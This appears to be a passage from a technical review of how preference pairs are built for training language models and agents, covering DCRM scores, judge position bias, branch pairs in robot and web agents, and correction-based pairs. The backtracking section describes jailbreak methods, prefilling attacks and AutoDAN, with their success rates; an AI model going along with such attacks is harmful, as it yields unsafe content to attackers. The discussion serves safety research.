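A correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and it was measured on dataset averages, not single pairs. The datasets with the highest DCRM were also often those whose answers came from the model being trained, and on-policy answers may help for other reasons. Huang and Goyal avoided this confound in a selection experiment, where they picked the pair with the highest DCRM for each prompt from a fixed pool of answers. With answers from Gemma and Mistral, this raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's win rate from 20.0% to 24.5%. With LLaMA-2-7B's own answers, it made almost no difference (22.4% either way), probably because those answers were already similar.

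Removing the quality gap from the formula, so that selection favours only the pairs with the smallest distance, lowered LLaMA-2-7B's win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%, not far above the 12.6% it had before training. Making two outputs more alike removes wanted differences as readily as unwanted ones.

The measure can be badly wrong for individual pairs, as the four test cases show. The quality gaps and distances below are invented but plausible.

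| Pair | Quality gap | Total distance | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / Low | 2 | 1.7 | 0.141 |
| "cannot" / "can't" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0083 |
| Refusal / compliance | 2 | 240 | 0.0016 |
| Two refusals | 0.2 | 60 | 0.0008 |

A gap of 0.1 between "cannot" and "can't" would be only noise in the reward model, yet that pair scores five times as high as the pair contrasting refusal with compliance. A larger quality gap could not fix this, because the numerator of the DCRM never exceeds 0.5, so at a distance of 240 the DCRM can't rise above 0.0021. For same-trajectory pairs, it is safer to require a minimum quality gap first and use DCRM only to choose among the pairs that pass. DCRM scores also depend on the reward model's units, so a threshold from one project means little in another.

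DCRM also misses any difference in quality that the reward model misses. If a reward model was trained on chat answers and doesn't compare the menu choice with the request, it may give High and Low the same score, which makes the DCRM zero. Neither distance measures how similar the two outputs are in the hidden representations of the model being trained, and this similarity matters for likelihood displacement.

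### Agreement between judges who see both orders

Many rules have no automatic checker, so the developer has to ask a language model which output follows them. Language models often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. The usual test is to ask twice, reversing the order of the outputs the second time, and accept the verdict only if the judge names the same output both times. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, on a sample of 1,120 pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed this test 25.3% of the time, Qwen3-4B 44.4% and Llama3-8B 76.2%.

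A failed test is some evidence about the pair as well as about the judge. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges and found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the two answers and only weakly on their length. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that the bias is most pronounced when the gap is small. So if a normally steady judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, the two outputs are probably hard to tell apart under the rule.

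How much we can infer from a judge's failure to tell two outputs apart depends on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared summaries in both orders. Excluding ties, the preferred summary changed with the order in 142 comparisons for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 908 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. In 87% of those 908, Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second summary both times. A developer who relied on Claude-Haiku-4.5 would discard many pairs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash could easily tell apart.

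Repeating the question in the same order can't replace swapping the two outputs, because a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest score in the study, 0.992, but was also among the most position-biased of the 16 judges.

Passing the swap test once is also weak evidence, because a judge that guesses will pick the same output in both orders half the time. If three judges guess independently, all six verdicts agree only one time in 32, so agreement among several judges is much stronger evidence. But real judges are less independent than that, because language models share many preferences. For example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. Swapping the outputs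 doesn't change which one is longer, so all the judges can agree in both orders and still be responding to length.

Agreement also doesn't show that two outputs differ in a relevant way. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and model judges on multilingual answers, found both over 90% consistent when the order of the answers changed. But when both answers contained made-up content, the model still picked a winner in 87% of cases, while the humans did so in 53%. If such a judge compared two refusals, it might well choose the politer one every time. Its verdict would be reliable, but the pair would still not be behaviourally distinct under a rule about withholding instructions.

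It is better to ask the judge about each output separately, in this case whether it explains how to break into the house. The answer is no for both refusals, so the developer discards that pair. For the refusal and the compliant answer, it is no and yes. This takes two calls to the judge, as many as the swap test, and avoids order bias because the judge sees one output at a time. The judge can still misread an output, and judges make more errors on close pairs. The method also works poorly for rules about degree, such as "be more concise", because both outputs might pass. For those rules, the best available check is probably to have several different judges compare the outputs in both orders.

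## Pairs that differ at one decision

A branch pair needs two behaviourally distinct actions for the same situation, but an agent takes only one of them in a single run. If it sets the priority to Low, that run has no example of setting it to High for comparison. Developers can return to the decision and get another action there, or look for a second run in which the agent reached the same point and acted differently.

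### Going back to the decision

One chore in Lee and colleagues' simulator is to clean a dusty electric fan with a paper towel and water. The robot's model, Qwen3-VL-32B, turns on the sink and wets the towel. Its next proposed action is to wipe the fan, which is still running. One of the benchmark's safety rules detects the hazard before the simulator executes the action. The critic, GPT-4o, then takes the scene as input and outputs advice to turn the fan off first. With this advice in its prompt, the robot's model generates a new action for the same step, turning the fan off. Lee and colleagues then delete the advice from the prompt, so that wiping the fan (rejected) and turning it off (chosen) follow the same context.

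Two steps later, the robot declares the job finished while the sink is still running. Only a check of the final state catches this, and the critic has to determine how far back to rewind the simulator. The run is missing only one final action, so the simulator returns to the moment before that declaration, and turning off the sink becomes the chosen action.

The robot's model therefore proposes both actions, and the benchmark's rules determine which one is unsafe. GPT-4o also filters the pairs, keeping those whose chosen action makes sense without the advice, lets the robot continue the task and removes the hazard. The rules fired 853 times in 608 runs, which gave 743 candidate pairs after Lee and colleagues merged duplicates. The filter and their own review left 633, and they trained on the 475 that came from training tasks.

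In 67 of the 743 candidates, the model repeated its unsafe action despite the advice. The filter removed 60 of these, and Lee and colleagues removed the other seven by hand. The two outputs in such a pair don't differ in behaviour, but each includes a sentence of reasoning, so DPO could still learn from differences in the reasoning. Good pairs have a milder form of the same problem. In the fan example, the rejected reasoning is about removing dust and the chosen reasoning is about electrical safety, so training rewards mentioning safety as well as turning off the fan.

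Deleting the advice from the training prompts matters. When Lee and colleagues left it in and tested the robot without it, the share of tasks the robot completed safely fell from 28.1% to 13.8%. One model trained this way generated a justification for turning off the fan that relied on guidance no longer in its prompt.

A search agent's situation is mostly text (the question, its earlier queries and the passages it has found), so a developer can return to any decision without a simulator. *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to correct what it calls drift. In one example, the agent should be looking for Einstein, but a passage mentions the physicist Lenard, and the agent starts searching for Lenard instead. Each later query looks sensible given the one before it.

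A judge that reads the drifting history can make the same mistake. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, therefore first writes a brief that restates the original target and constraints, lists what the agent has confirmed and what is missing, and notes any drift. It then assesses the student's next step without seeing what that step retrieved. If the step contains a specific error and the run ended with a wrong answer, the teacher writes a correction. The correction is the chosen output and the student's step is the rejected one. If the teacher can't identify a clearly better step, it produces no pair.

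The brief seems worth including. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, students reached 29.6% accuracy with it and 21.2% without it. In a manual check of 50 steps, the brief cut the teacher's false alarms about drift from four to one, although the teacher missed two real cases instead of one.

Niu and colleagues build other pairs to teach the agent when to stop. They take a successful run and find the first point where the student gives a correct answer that the evidence supports. That answer is the chosen output. The teacher writes the rejected one, a plausible but unnecessary further search. A final check discards any pair whose outputs differ only in their reasoning and not in the action or its content, such as the search query.

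The two procedures together produced 2,424 pairs from 983 questions. None of the four variants in Niu and colleagues' main ablation removes the stopping pairs, so it is hard to tell how much those pairs contribute.

### Finding the same decision in another run

Verma's web agent can't return to an earlier step, because the data consists of recorded runs. A guardrail program labels each step PASS or FAIL. If two attempts at the same goal reach the same page, a passing action from one and a failing action from the other form a pair. Claude proposed both actions. The number of pairs depends on how often two attempts reach the same page and their next actions get different labels.

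Verma evaluates this stage of training by checking whether the agent passes the guardrail more often than it did after supervised fine-tuning. The weakness of this test is that the same program labels the pairs and scores the agent. If the program only checks whether the agent submitted the form, an agent that submitted it with the priority set to Low would still pass. Verma gives a similar warning about the checker for the later reinforcement learning stage, and the plan ends with a separate test of safety and task success.

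*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It compares a failed run with a successful run of the same or an equivalent task, and finds the first step at which the two runs act differently although the computer is still in a functionally equivalent state. The failed run's step is the rejected output. For the chosen output, a vision-language model adapts the reasoning and action from the successful run. If nothing in that run matches, a general model writes a new step.

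They build another pair from the step after the mistake. Suppose the agent has opened the wrong menu. In the rejected output, the agent carries on as if the right menu were open, while in the chosen output it notes that the screen is not what it expected and plans a way back. An agent trained on both pairs should make the mistake less often and notice when it has made it.

DPO on these pairs raised the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, by 3.2 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and by 3.0 points for a 72-billion-parameter one. These gains are relative to the same models after the previous stage, in which they learned from their own successful runs. The comparison doesn't show how much each type of pair contributed. Xue and colleagues report that scores on such tasks vary between tests even when the model always picks its most probable output, because delays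 and small rendering differences affect the runs, but the similar gains on both models make chance a less likely explanation.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs during reinforcement learning, from runs that training already collects. The model attempts each task eight times, and the method splits these runs into two fixed halves. Within one half, it looks for two runs that took different actions in the same state and with the same progress on a checklist for the task. It tries to match exact states first, then uses coarser descriptions if too few runs match.

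The other half decides which action was better. Let $\hat p(a)$ be the success rate among the runs in that half that took action $a$ in the matching situation. The method computes

$$\hat u = \hat p(a) - \hat p(b), \qquad w = |\hat u|\,\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,q,$$

where $w$ is the pair's weight in the loss and $n$ is the number of runs behind whichever action has fewer. The constant $\kappa$ reduces the weight when $n$ is small, and $q$ depends on whether the match was exact or coarse. If $|\hat u|$ is below a threshold, the method discards the pair. Using separate halves means that a lucky run can't serve as evidence for its own decision.

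Suppose one run in the first half set High and another set Low at the same priority menu. In the second half, two runs set High and succeeded, one set Low and failed, and the fourth never reached the menu. Then $\hat u = 1 - 0 = 1$ and $n = 1$. With $\kappa = 1$ and $q = 1$, the weight is one half.

The threshold is less selective than it sounds, because with four runs the smallest nonzero difference between the two actions' success rates is one third (when one run took one action and three took the other). Any threshold up to one third therefore discards only exact ties. The remaining differences can also be due entirely to chance. If both actions succeed half the time and each was taken in only one run, the outcomes will differ in half of all cases, and the difference in success rates will then be the largest possible.

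Zhang and colleagues keep at most four pairs per task, or 64 per update, and add their loss to GraphGPO, an existing method that assigns credit to individual steps. Their pair loss resembles DPO but averages over the tokens of each response. Each response keeps its own history, and the two histories can differ in wording, so these are not strictly same-trajectory pairs.

With Qwen2.5 models, the new method's gains over GraphGPO were only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The smallest gain was on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, where success rose from 80.7% to 81.2%. That is no evidence of an improvement, because the new method's three training runs had a standard deviation of 5.0 points. The gains on WebShop with two Qwen3 models were more encouraging, at 4.0 and 5.2 points.

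### One decision or the whole run

Cancelling the shared history should help most when a few steps decide the outcome, as in household safety. Lee and colleagues tested this by training the same model on equal amounts of data in several forms. Their whole-run pairs contrast a safe run with an unsafe one, and in a stricter version both runs also complete the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed safely, then the percentage completed, safely or not.

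| | Original tasks (32) | Extra object in the room (147) | Different target object (138) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.1 / 65.6 | 5.1 / 89.9 | 4.8 / 80.3 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 21.9 / 59.4 | 34.7 / 71.4 | 43.4 / 75.5 |
| Whole-run pairs | 0.0 / 65.6 | 11.8 / 61.3 | 7.5 / 74.8 |
| Whole-run pairs, both runs complete the task | 0.0 / 59.4 | 9.7 / 79.6 | 6.3 / 77.4 |
| Branch pairs | 28.1 / 59.4 | 35.5 / 81.9 | 46.9 / 69.4 |

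The model trained on whole-run pairs learned very little about safety. In one task, the robot had to wipe a dirty plate before putting a peach on it, but this model skipped the wiping and declared itself finished. The branch-pair model had a short round of supervised training first, but this doesn't explain the gap, because training on branch pairs alone still reached 25.0% on the original tasks. Help from the critic, GPT-4o, may explain part of the gap. The branch pairs contain safe actions that the model found only after reading GPT-4o's advice, whereas the whole-run pairs rely on the model's own safe runs.

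The lead over imitation is much less certain. On the original tasks, the branch-pair model had nine safe completions and the imitation model had seven. On the variant with an extra object, the lead was about one task out of 147. Lee and colleagues trained each model once and chose the best checkpoint using the same 32 tasks on which they report results. Twenty training steps after the chosen checkpoint, the branch-pair model's score had dropped from 28.1% to 16.1%, a bigger difference than the one between the two methods. Branch pairs do look better on a finer measure, the share of individual safety conditions the robot satisfied. With an extra object in the room, this was 58.9%, against 39.0% for imitation.

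A GPT-4o critic that checks every step while the robot works gives better results than any of the trained models, with 40.6% of the original tasks completed safely. But it needs a call at every step, so in about 235 tasks it would use the same number of calls as building and filtering the branch pairs did (1,875).

Niu and colleagues also compared training on single decisions with training on whole runs, although their whole-run method imitates the teacher's searches and uses no rejected outputs. Both methods used the same starting model, questions and teacher. Bamboogle has 125 questions that require combining several facts.

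| | Bamboogle, exact match (%) | BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8 | 14.9 |
| Imitation of the teacher's whole runs | 36.8 | 24.8 |
| Pairs at single decisions | 42.4 | 29.6 |

The 5.6-point lead on Bamboogle is only seven questions. The lead on BrowseComp-Plus is statistically significant, and the method also improved a stronger student, Qwen3.5-4B, from 37.4% to 44.0%. The comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the short outputs, from the rejected examples or from starting in situations the student itself had reached. Whole-run DPO on the same searches would have helped separate these three explanations.

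Some results favour longer outputs. When Lee and colleagues changed the target object, both versions of whole-run training produced higher task completion rates than branch pairs did (74.8% and 77.4%, against 69.4%), ignoring safety. In Abdin and colleagues' work on Phi-4, full-length pairs improved chat answers more than one-token pairs did, though the two sets differed in other ways. This is plausible because a chat answer's quality depends on its organisation and tone as well as on a few decisive words. Similarly, an agent that checks the form after every field makes no single bad decision but may be too slow to be useful, which only a comparison of longer stretches would show.

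In *Playpen*, single-reply pairs outnumber whole-dialogue pairs by more than eight to one, which complicates any comparison between them. Training on all the pairs would favour the single-reply ones because there are more of them. Cutting them to the same number would also be unfair, because producing many pairs from one run is part of their advantage. For a developer who pays mainly for simulator time, the most useful comparison would hold the number of runs fixed.

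Hierarchical preference learning trains on whole runs, short groups of steps and single steps together, so it doesn't have to choose one length. A group can capture a sub-task, such as wetting a towel, turning off a fan and wiping the fan, where the value of the first step depends on the steps that follow.

### Situations that only look the same

Two runs can show the same page but have different histories. Suppose the agent is on a completed form in both runs but has already submitted it in one of them. Clicking Submit again in that run creates a duplicate, while the same click is correct in the other run. If a developer copies the correct click into the history where the form was already submitted, training on the pair teaches the agent to submit forms twice.

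Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in ALFWorld. The agent stood empty-handed at the same countertop twice, but before the second visit it had found and moved an object it needed. From a description of the scene alone, the two visits would look like the same decision.

The error can be large. Suppose that runs which have already moved the object succeed 80% of the time whatever they do next, and the others succeed 20% of the time. There are equally many of both. The agent takes action A in three quarters of the advanced visits and in one quarter of the others, and takes action B the rest of the time. The success rates are then

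$$\hat p(A) = 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65, \qquad \hat p(B) = 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.35.$$

A gap of 0.30 appears although neither action has any effect. Collecting more runs would only make the wrong label look more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to match on the progress checklist as well as the state. In all four settings they tested, this gave higher average success than matching on either one alone. For WebShop, however, the checklist uses information from the program that scores the purchases. Stricter matching also leaves fewer runs for evaluating each action.

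Restoring a saved state is safer but doesn't always give an exact match. When Xue and colleagues prepared examples of self-correction for an earlier training stage, they returned the computer to its state before an error and discarded cases where the restored state differed from the original. Their agent sees only the five most recent screenshots, with older steps reduced to text, so two situations can look identical to the agent even when the computer's files or settings differ.

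Lee and colleagues' simulator restores states exactly, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. For physical robots, they suggest that a person or safety monitor could intercept an unsafe proposal and supply a correction before the robot acts, but they haven't tested this. With any method, a developer can reread the chosen action against the history that will be in the prompt, to check whether the agent could take that action at that point and had reason to. This would catch a click on a button that doesn't exist, but it might not catch the second submission.

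### Actions the model would never take

A clear difference between two actions isn't enough if the model almost never takes the chosen one. Suppose each action is a single token, and the reference model gives the chosen one a probability of 0.0001 and the rejected one 0.60. Training then raises the chosen token's raw score by 0.693 and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, as in the earlier example with High and Low.

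| | Chosen | Rejected | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After | 0.0003 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The model takes the wrong action less often, but nearly all of the probability goes to actions that nobody judged. The margin is 1.386, the same as when training made High the more likely choice.

Lee and colleagues deal with this by having the robot's own model write the chosen action and by training on those actions before DPO. The results don't clearly show that this extra round of training helps. With DPO, it raised safe completions on the original tasks from eight to nine out of 32, but with a different preference loss, APO-zero, it lowered them from seven to four.

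Relying on the model's own corrections also limits what it can learn. On SafetyALFRED, another household benchmark, Lee and colleagues worked from recorded runs and gave the model a hint naming the type of hazard. This produced 367 usable pairs, and accuracy on hazardous steps rose from 27.4% to 43.8%. But the hints produced no pairs for food spoilage or for falls and trips, and accuracy on spoilage stayed at 7.9%. A stronger model might have supplied the missing actions.

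The corrections in Niu and colleagues' pairs come from a stronger model. Replacing them with the student's own corrections lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 29.6% to 21.7%, which is worse than imitating whole runs. This is good evidence that a chosen output from another model can work. It doesn't show that the student's likelihood of writing that output is irrelevant, because a 4-billion-parameter student probably also writes worse corrections. A fairer test would compare equally good corrections that differ in how likely the student was to write them.

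The teacher's corrections also worked better when the teacher could see the student's step and its error. Accuracy was 24.6% when it could not. A correction that starts from the student's own query may be more relevant and closer to what the student could have written.

The stopping pairs have the opposite problem, because the teacher writes the rejected output, an extra search that the student might never have made. An unnecessary search that the student made in another run would be a more useful rejected output.

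Xue and colleagues argue strongly for on-policy data and hypothesize that other data pushes training off course in a way that is hard to undo. Their own pairs are only partly on-policy, since a general model writes some of the chosen steps, but DPO still helped. Verma's pairs are the furthest from on-policy, as both actions come from Claude. A developer can check whether pairs are off-policy before training by computing the student's log-probabilities for both outputs, which DPO needs anyway.

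### Harm that appears many steps later

Of the 853 violations in Lee and colleagues' runs, 585 were found only after the robot had finished. Such a run is easy to label, but where the pair should branch is less clear. When the robot left a sink running, for example, turning it on had been necessary, and so had the steps that followed. The mistake was finishing without turning it off. The critic therefore goes back only as far as it must to remove the hazard. If the robot has put something in a dangerous place, the critic returns to the step where it did so.

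This is harder when the reason an action is unsafe lies in an earlier action or state, as it did in 390 of the 743 candidate pairs. Going back and choosing again avoided the hazard in 255 of these cases, or 65%. Since the filter removes failed repairs, hazards that are difficult to trace are probably less common in the training data than in the original runs. After training, the robot still completed ten of the 32 original tasks unsafely, and in nine of those it left a hazard behind at the end.

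Xue and colleagues' search for the first difference can also find one that didn't cause the failure. Suppose the successful run fills in the title before the description, and the failed run does the reverse. The runs differ at the first field, but the failed run goes wrong only later, when it sets the priority to Low. A pair built at the first difference would train the agent to prefer one harmless order over another. The diagnosis has to establish that the difference caused the failure, and agreement with a successful run isn't enough to show that.

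Niu and colleagues' teacher is given only the information available to the student at the time. This prevents corrections that depend on hindsight, but the teacher can't flag a query whose harm is visible only in later results. Using the run's final outcome as well helps to some extent. Choosing pairs using both the teacher's assessment and the final outcome worked better than using either alone on all four reported measures.

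Zhang and colleagues also base their labels on final outcomes, so harm that appears late automatically counts against an action, provided the final score includes it. The labels are noisy, however, because there are only four runs to judge by.

A more direct check is to run the agent to the end several times from each action, as Pivotal Token Search does for mathematics. Detecting a moderate difference takes many continuations. If one action leads to success 70% of the time and the other 50%, 16 continuations of each give a standard error of about 0.17 for a difference of 0.20. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.07. Lee and colleagues used 64.2 GPU-hours to collect 608 runs. At that rate, checking their 475 pairs with 100 continuations per action could take up to 10,000 GPU-hours, so a developer would have to reserve the check for pairs where neither a rule nor a critic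 can locate the mistake.

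## Pairs made from a correction or from opposite instructions

The branch pairs described so far mostly train a model to avoid a mistake. A correction pair can also begin after the mistake, so that the model learns to repair it. No training prevents every error, and a model may recognise a bad answer more easily once part of it is written.

### Abandoning an unsafe start

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to abandon an answer that has started badly. The model outputs a special reset marker and writes a new answer with the abandoned text still in its context. The software deletes the abandoned text before returning the reply. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. An ordinarily trained model writes it, while the backtracking model writes "Sure,", resets, and asks the user to explain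 the request in a non-violent way.

The training data contains a safe answer $s$ and an unsafe answer $u$ for each harmful prompt. Cut the safe answer into a beginning $s_1$ and a remainder $s_2$, cut the unsafe one into $u_1$ and $u_2$, and write $R$ for the reset marker. The two kinds of preference pair are then

$$u_1\,R\,s \;\succ\; u_1\,u_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_1\,s_2 \;\succ\; s_1\,R\,u,$$

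with the chosen output to the left of each $\succ$. The left-hand pair rewards abandoning an unsafe start, and the right-hand pair punishes abandoning a safe one. Both are same-trajectory pairs, since the two outputs share $u_1$ or $s_1$ and part at the marker.

With only the left-hand pairs, the marker would appear in every chosen output and no rejected one, so the model could lower the loss by resetting after any start. The right-hand pairs put the marker in the rejected output, so the model has to use the text before the marker to determine whether to reset.

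The rejected output in the right-hand pairs has two faults, a needless reset and an unsafe answer, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe answer while still resetting needlessly. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair in which the needless reset would be the only fault, because a different safe answer would follow the marker, but they did not try it.

Before DPO, supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reset after an unsafe start. Both stages mixed 1,367 pairs of safety data with 12,260 pairs of general data. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful prompts and how often the backtracking models reset.

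| | Gemma-2-2B, unsafe (%) | Gemma-2-2B, resets (%) | Llama-3-8B, unsafe (%) | Llama-3-8B, resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.6 | – | 5.3 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | 10.8 | – | 5.2 | – |
| Backtracking, fine-tuning only | 9.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Backtracking, fine-tuning and DPO | 6.1 | 60.6 | 1.5 | 49.9 |

Training on preference pairs taught the models to use resets, but imitating resets hardly did. On MT-Bench, helpfulness rose slightly for Llama (6.68 to 7.12) and fell slightly for Gemma (5.20 to 4.96). The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the safety pairs and graded the answers, which could make the results look better than they are. But the ordinary models trained on the same selected data, so this probably doesn't explain the gap between them and the models trained to reset.

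The gains were largest against prefilling attacks, which closely resemble the training pairs. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that." They succeeded 85.0% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% against the backtracking one. The success rate of AutoDAN, which searches for long, natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, fell only from 84.0% to 37.0%. The backtracking model reset on 84.5% of the AutoDAN prompts, so on at least 21.5% of them it reset and still gave an unsafe answer.

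### Revising a whole draft

A developer can also leave the mistake out of the chosen output. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct draft an answer and GPT-4-turbo revise it as little as possible to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision is the chosen output and the draft is the rejected one. They call this method CLAIR, for contrastive learning from AI revisions. In one example, the revision keeps the draft's outline but corrects the number of Parisian restaurants from two to three.

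These are correction pairs in a looser sense. The two outputs share a history only up to the first edit. Unchanged sentences after that point follow different text in each output, so their terms may not cancel in the loss.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. In one, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers from the Llama model. Another used existing judgements of answers written by other models, mostly weaker than Llama. The last was an ablation in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch, without seeing Llama's draft, so the chosen answer still came from the stronger model but was no longer a close revision of the rejected one.

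They trained with DPO and several other losses, including their own APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}zero}} = -\,\sigma(\hat r_c) + \sigma(\hat r_r).$$

As before, $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs. APO-zero scores the change in each output's probability separately and is designed to make the chosen output more probable and the rejected one less probable. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of questions from MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints.

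| Dataset | Word overlap within pairs (%) | DPO, June set | APO-zero, June set | APO-zero, August set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised drafts (CLAIR) | 43.1 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Judged, the model's own answers | 39.1 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Judged, other models' answers | 18.1 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| Stronger model's answer from scratch | 24.4 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

Revised drafts (CLAIR) gave the best result, but it depended on the loss. With plain DPO, judged pairs of the model's own answers did much better on the June set. They also did better on AlpacaEval, where their best gain was 7.63 points against 5.08 for CLAIR. Picking the best checkpoint on the test itself inflates all the figures in the table. Averaged over checkpoints, with each dataset's best loss, CLAIR leads 2.93 points to 1.60 on the June set and 4.39 to 3.06 on the August set. This advantage is real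 but modest, and CLAIR needs a stronger model to write every chosen output.

In the ablation, supervised fine-tuning on answers GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, without any contrast, gained 2.45 points on the June set and 5.05 on the August set, so the answers were good enough to imitate. Training on the contrast between these answers and Llama's drafts hurt performance, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute to irrelevant differences between the two outputs.

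The amount of difference can't fully explain the result, because judged answers from other models overlapped even less than the from-scratch pairs (18.1% against 24.4%) and still improved the model. The from-scratch pairs may instead have had the problem that Huang and Goyal saw with Gemma and Mistral, where one model wrote every chosen output and another wrote every rejected one. A revision keeps most of the draft's wording, so it has fewer of the stronger model's traits.

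### Repairing a failed solution

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a stronger reviser is unnecessary. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show the model the correct answer and have it repair its own failed solutions. Their method, PACE, is an alternative to sampling many solutions to a hard problem until one passes the answer checker.

Solutions found late in such a search are often right by luck. Human experts reread accepted solutions and judged 28% of them to be false positives when it had taken two attempts to get both a pass and a fail, and 49% when it had taken five to eight.

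PACE works as follows:

1. Sample two solutions. If both are correct, discard the problem. If only one is, the two form an ordinary preference pair.
2. If both are wrong, show the model one of them together with the correct answer, and ask it to find where the reasoning went wrong and write a corrected solution.
3. Remove the final answer from the corrected solution and let the model complete it again. Keep the solution only if the model arrives at the correct answer from the reasoning alone.
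4. Use the corrected solution as the chosen output and the failed one as the rejected output.

Step 3 is included because a model that knows the answer can write plausible steps that don't lead to it. Step 3 can't catch every flaw, since wrong reasoning sometimes ends in the right answer.

The method generates at most three solutions per problem, at least 5.3 times fewer than a search with 16 samples. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the relative processing time per problem in brackets.

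| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 samples, no repairs | 21.7 (0.8) | 56.7 (0.9) | 56.7 (1.4) |
| 16 samples, no repairs | 20.7 (4.0) | 57.8 (5.2) | 56.9 (7.2) |
| PACE | 22.2 (0.8) | 57.5 (1.0) | 57.6 (1.7) |

PACE roughly matches or beats the 16-sample search in about a fifth to a quarter of the time, but most of that saving comes from taking only two samples. Adding repairs to the two samples improved results by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 points, with reported standard deviations of up to 0.7. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, trained without long reasoning, PACE reached 34.1% and the 16-sample search reached 36.3%.

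The ablations on Llama show how much accuracy depends on the quality of the repair. Showing the model the correct answer but not its failed solution lowered accuracy from 22.2% to 18.0%, and removing the check in step 3 lowered it to 21.0%. Both are below the 21.7% that the model reached without repairs, so a poor correction can be worse than none. Replacing the failed solution with a random wrong one gave 19.8%, which supports pairing a correction with the mistake it corrects. Imitating the corrected solutions without any rejected outputs gave 11.0%, well below the untrained model.

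Rao and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the correct answers with 0. The 16-sample search found a solution matching the false answer for 28.1% of the affected problems, and PACE did so for 4.9%. After four rounds of training, PACE reached 20.4% accuracy and the 16-sample search reached 19.1%. Their explanation is that a long search is more likely to turn up bad reasoning that fits a bad label. This can't be the only factor, because the two-sample method matched just 4.3% of the false answers and still ended with only 12.7% accuracy.

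### Corrections made by people

When a person stops a robot and redirects it, the robot's planned continuation and the person's correction form a preference pair. Both start from the same state, so there is no need to rewind the robot. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 such corrections from 120 people who supervised a robotic arm as it picked up and placed objects.

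Wang and Fitzgerald trained a value function $V$, which assigns a number to the robot's behaviour, so that preferred behaviour gets a higher value. On this model, the probability that a person prefers behaviour $a$ to behaviour $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{V(a)-V(b)}{\sigma_p}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_p$ is the assumed noise. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the sigmoid.

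Some pairs compare the corrected motion with the plan it replaced, either as whole motions or at 30 matching points along the way. Others compare moments before the person intervened. Wang and Fitzgerald assumed that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse as the intervention approached, so each moment is preferred to the next. In an alternative version, the value can rise to a peak before it falls.

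The pairs from after the intervention, when compared at matching points, were better for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Their error, measured as the divergence between the inferred and true goal distributions, was 0.073, against 0.159 for the steady-decline pairs and 0.703 for comparisons of whole motions. The steady-decline pairs were better for predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 for the pairs compared at matching points. Combining two value functions, one from each source, did well on both tasks but not significantly better than the best single source on either.

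A correction therefore shows that the person preferred the new behaviour to the plan, and its timing gives some information about what came before. It shows that the new behaviour was an acceptable recovery, but not that it was the best available. Wang and Fitzgerald assume the order of the earlier moments, which nobody ranked, and the predictions support that order only indirectly.

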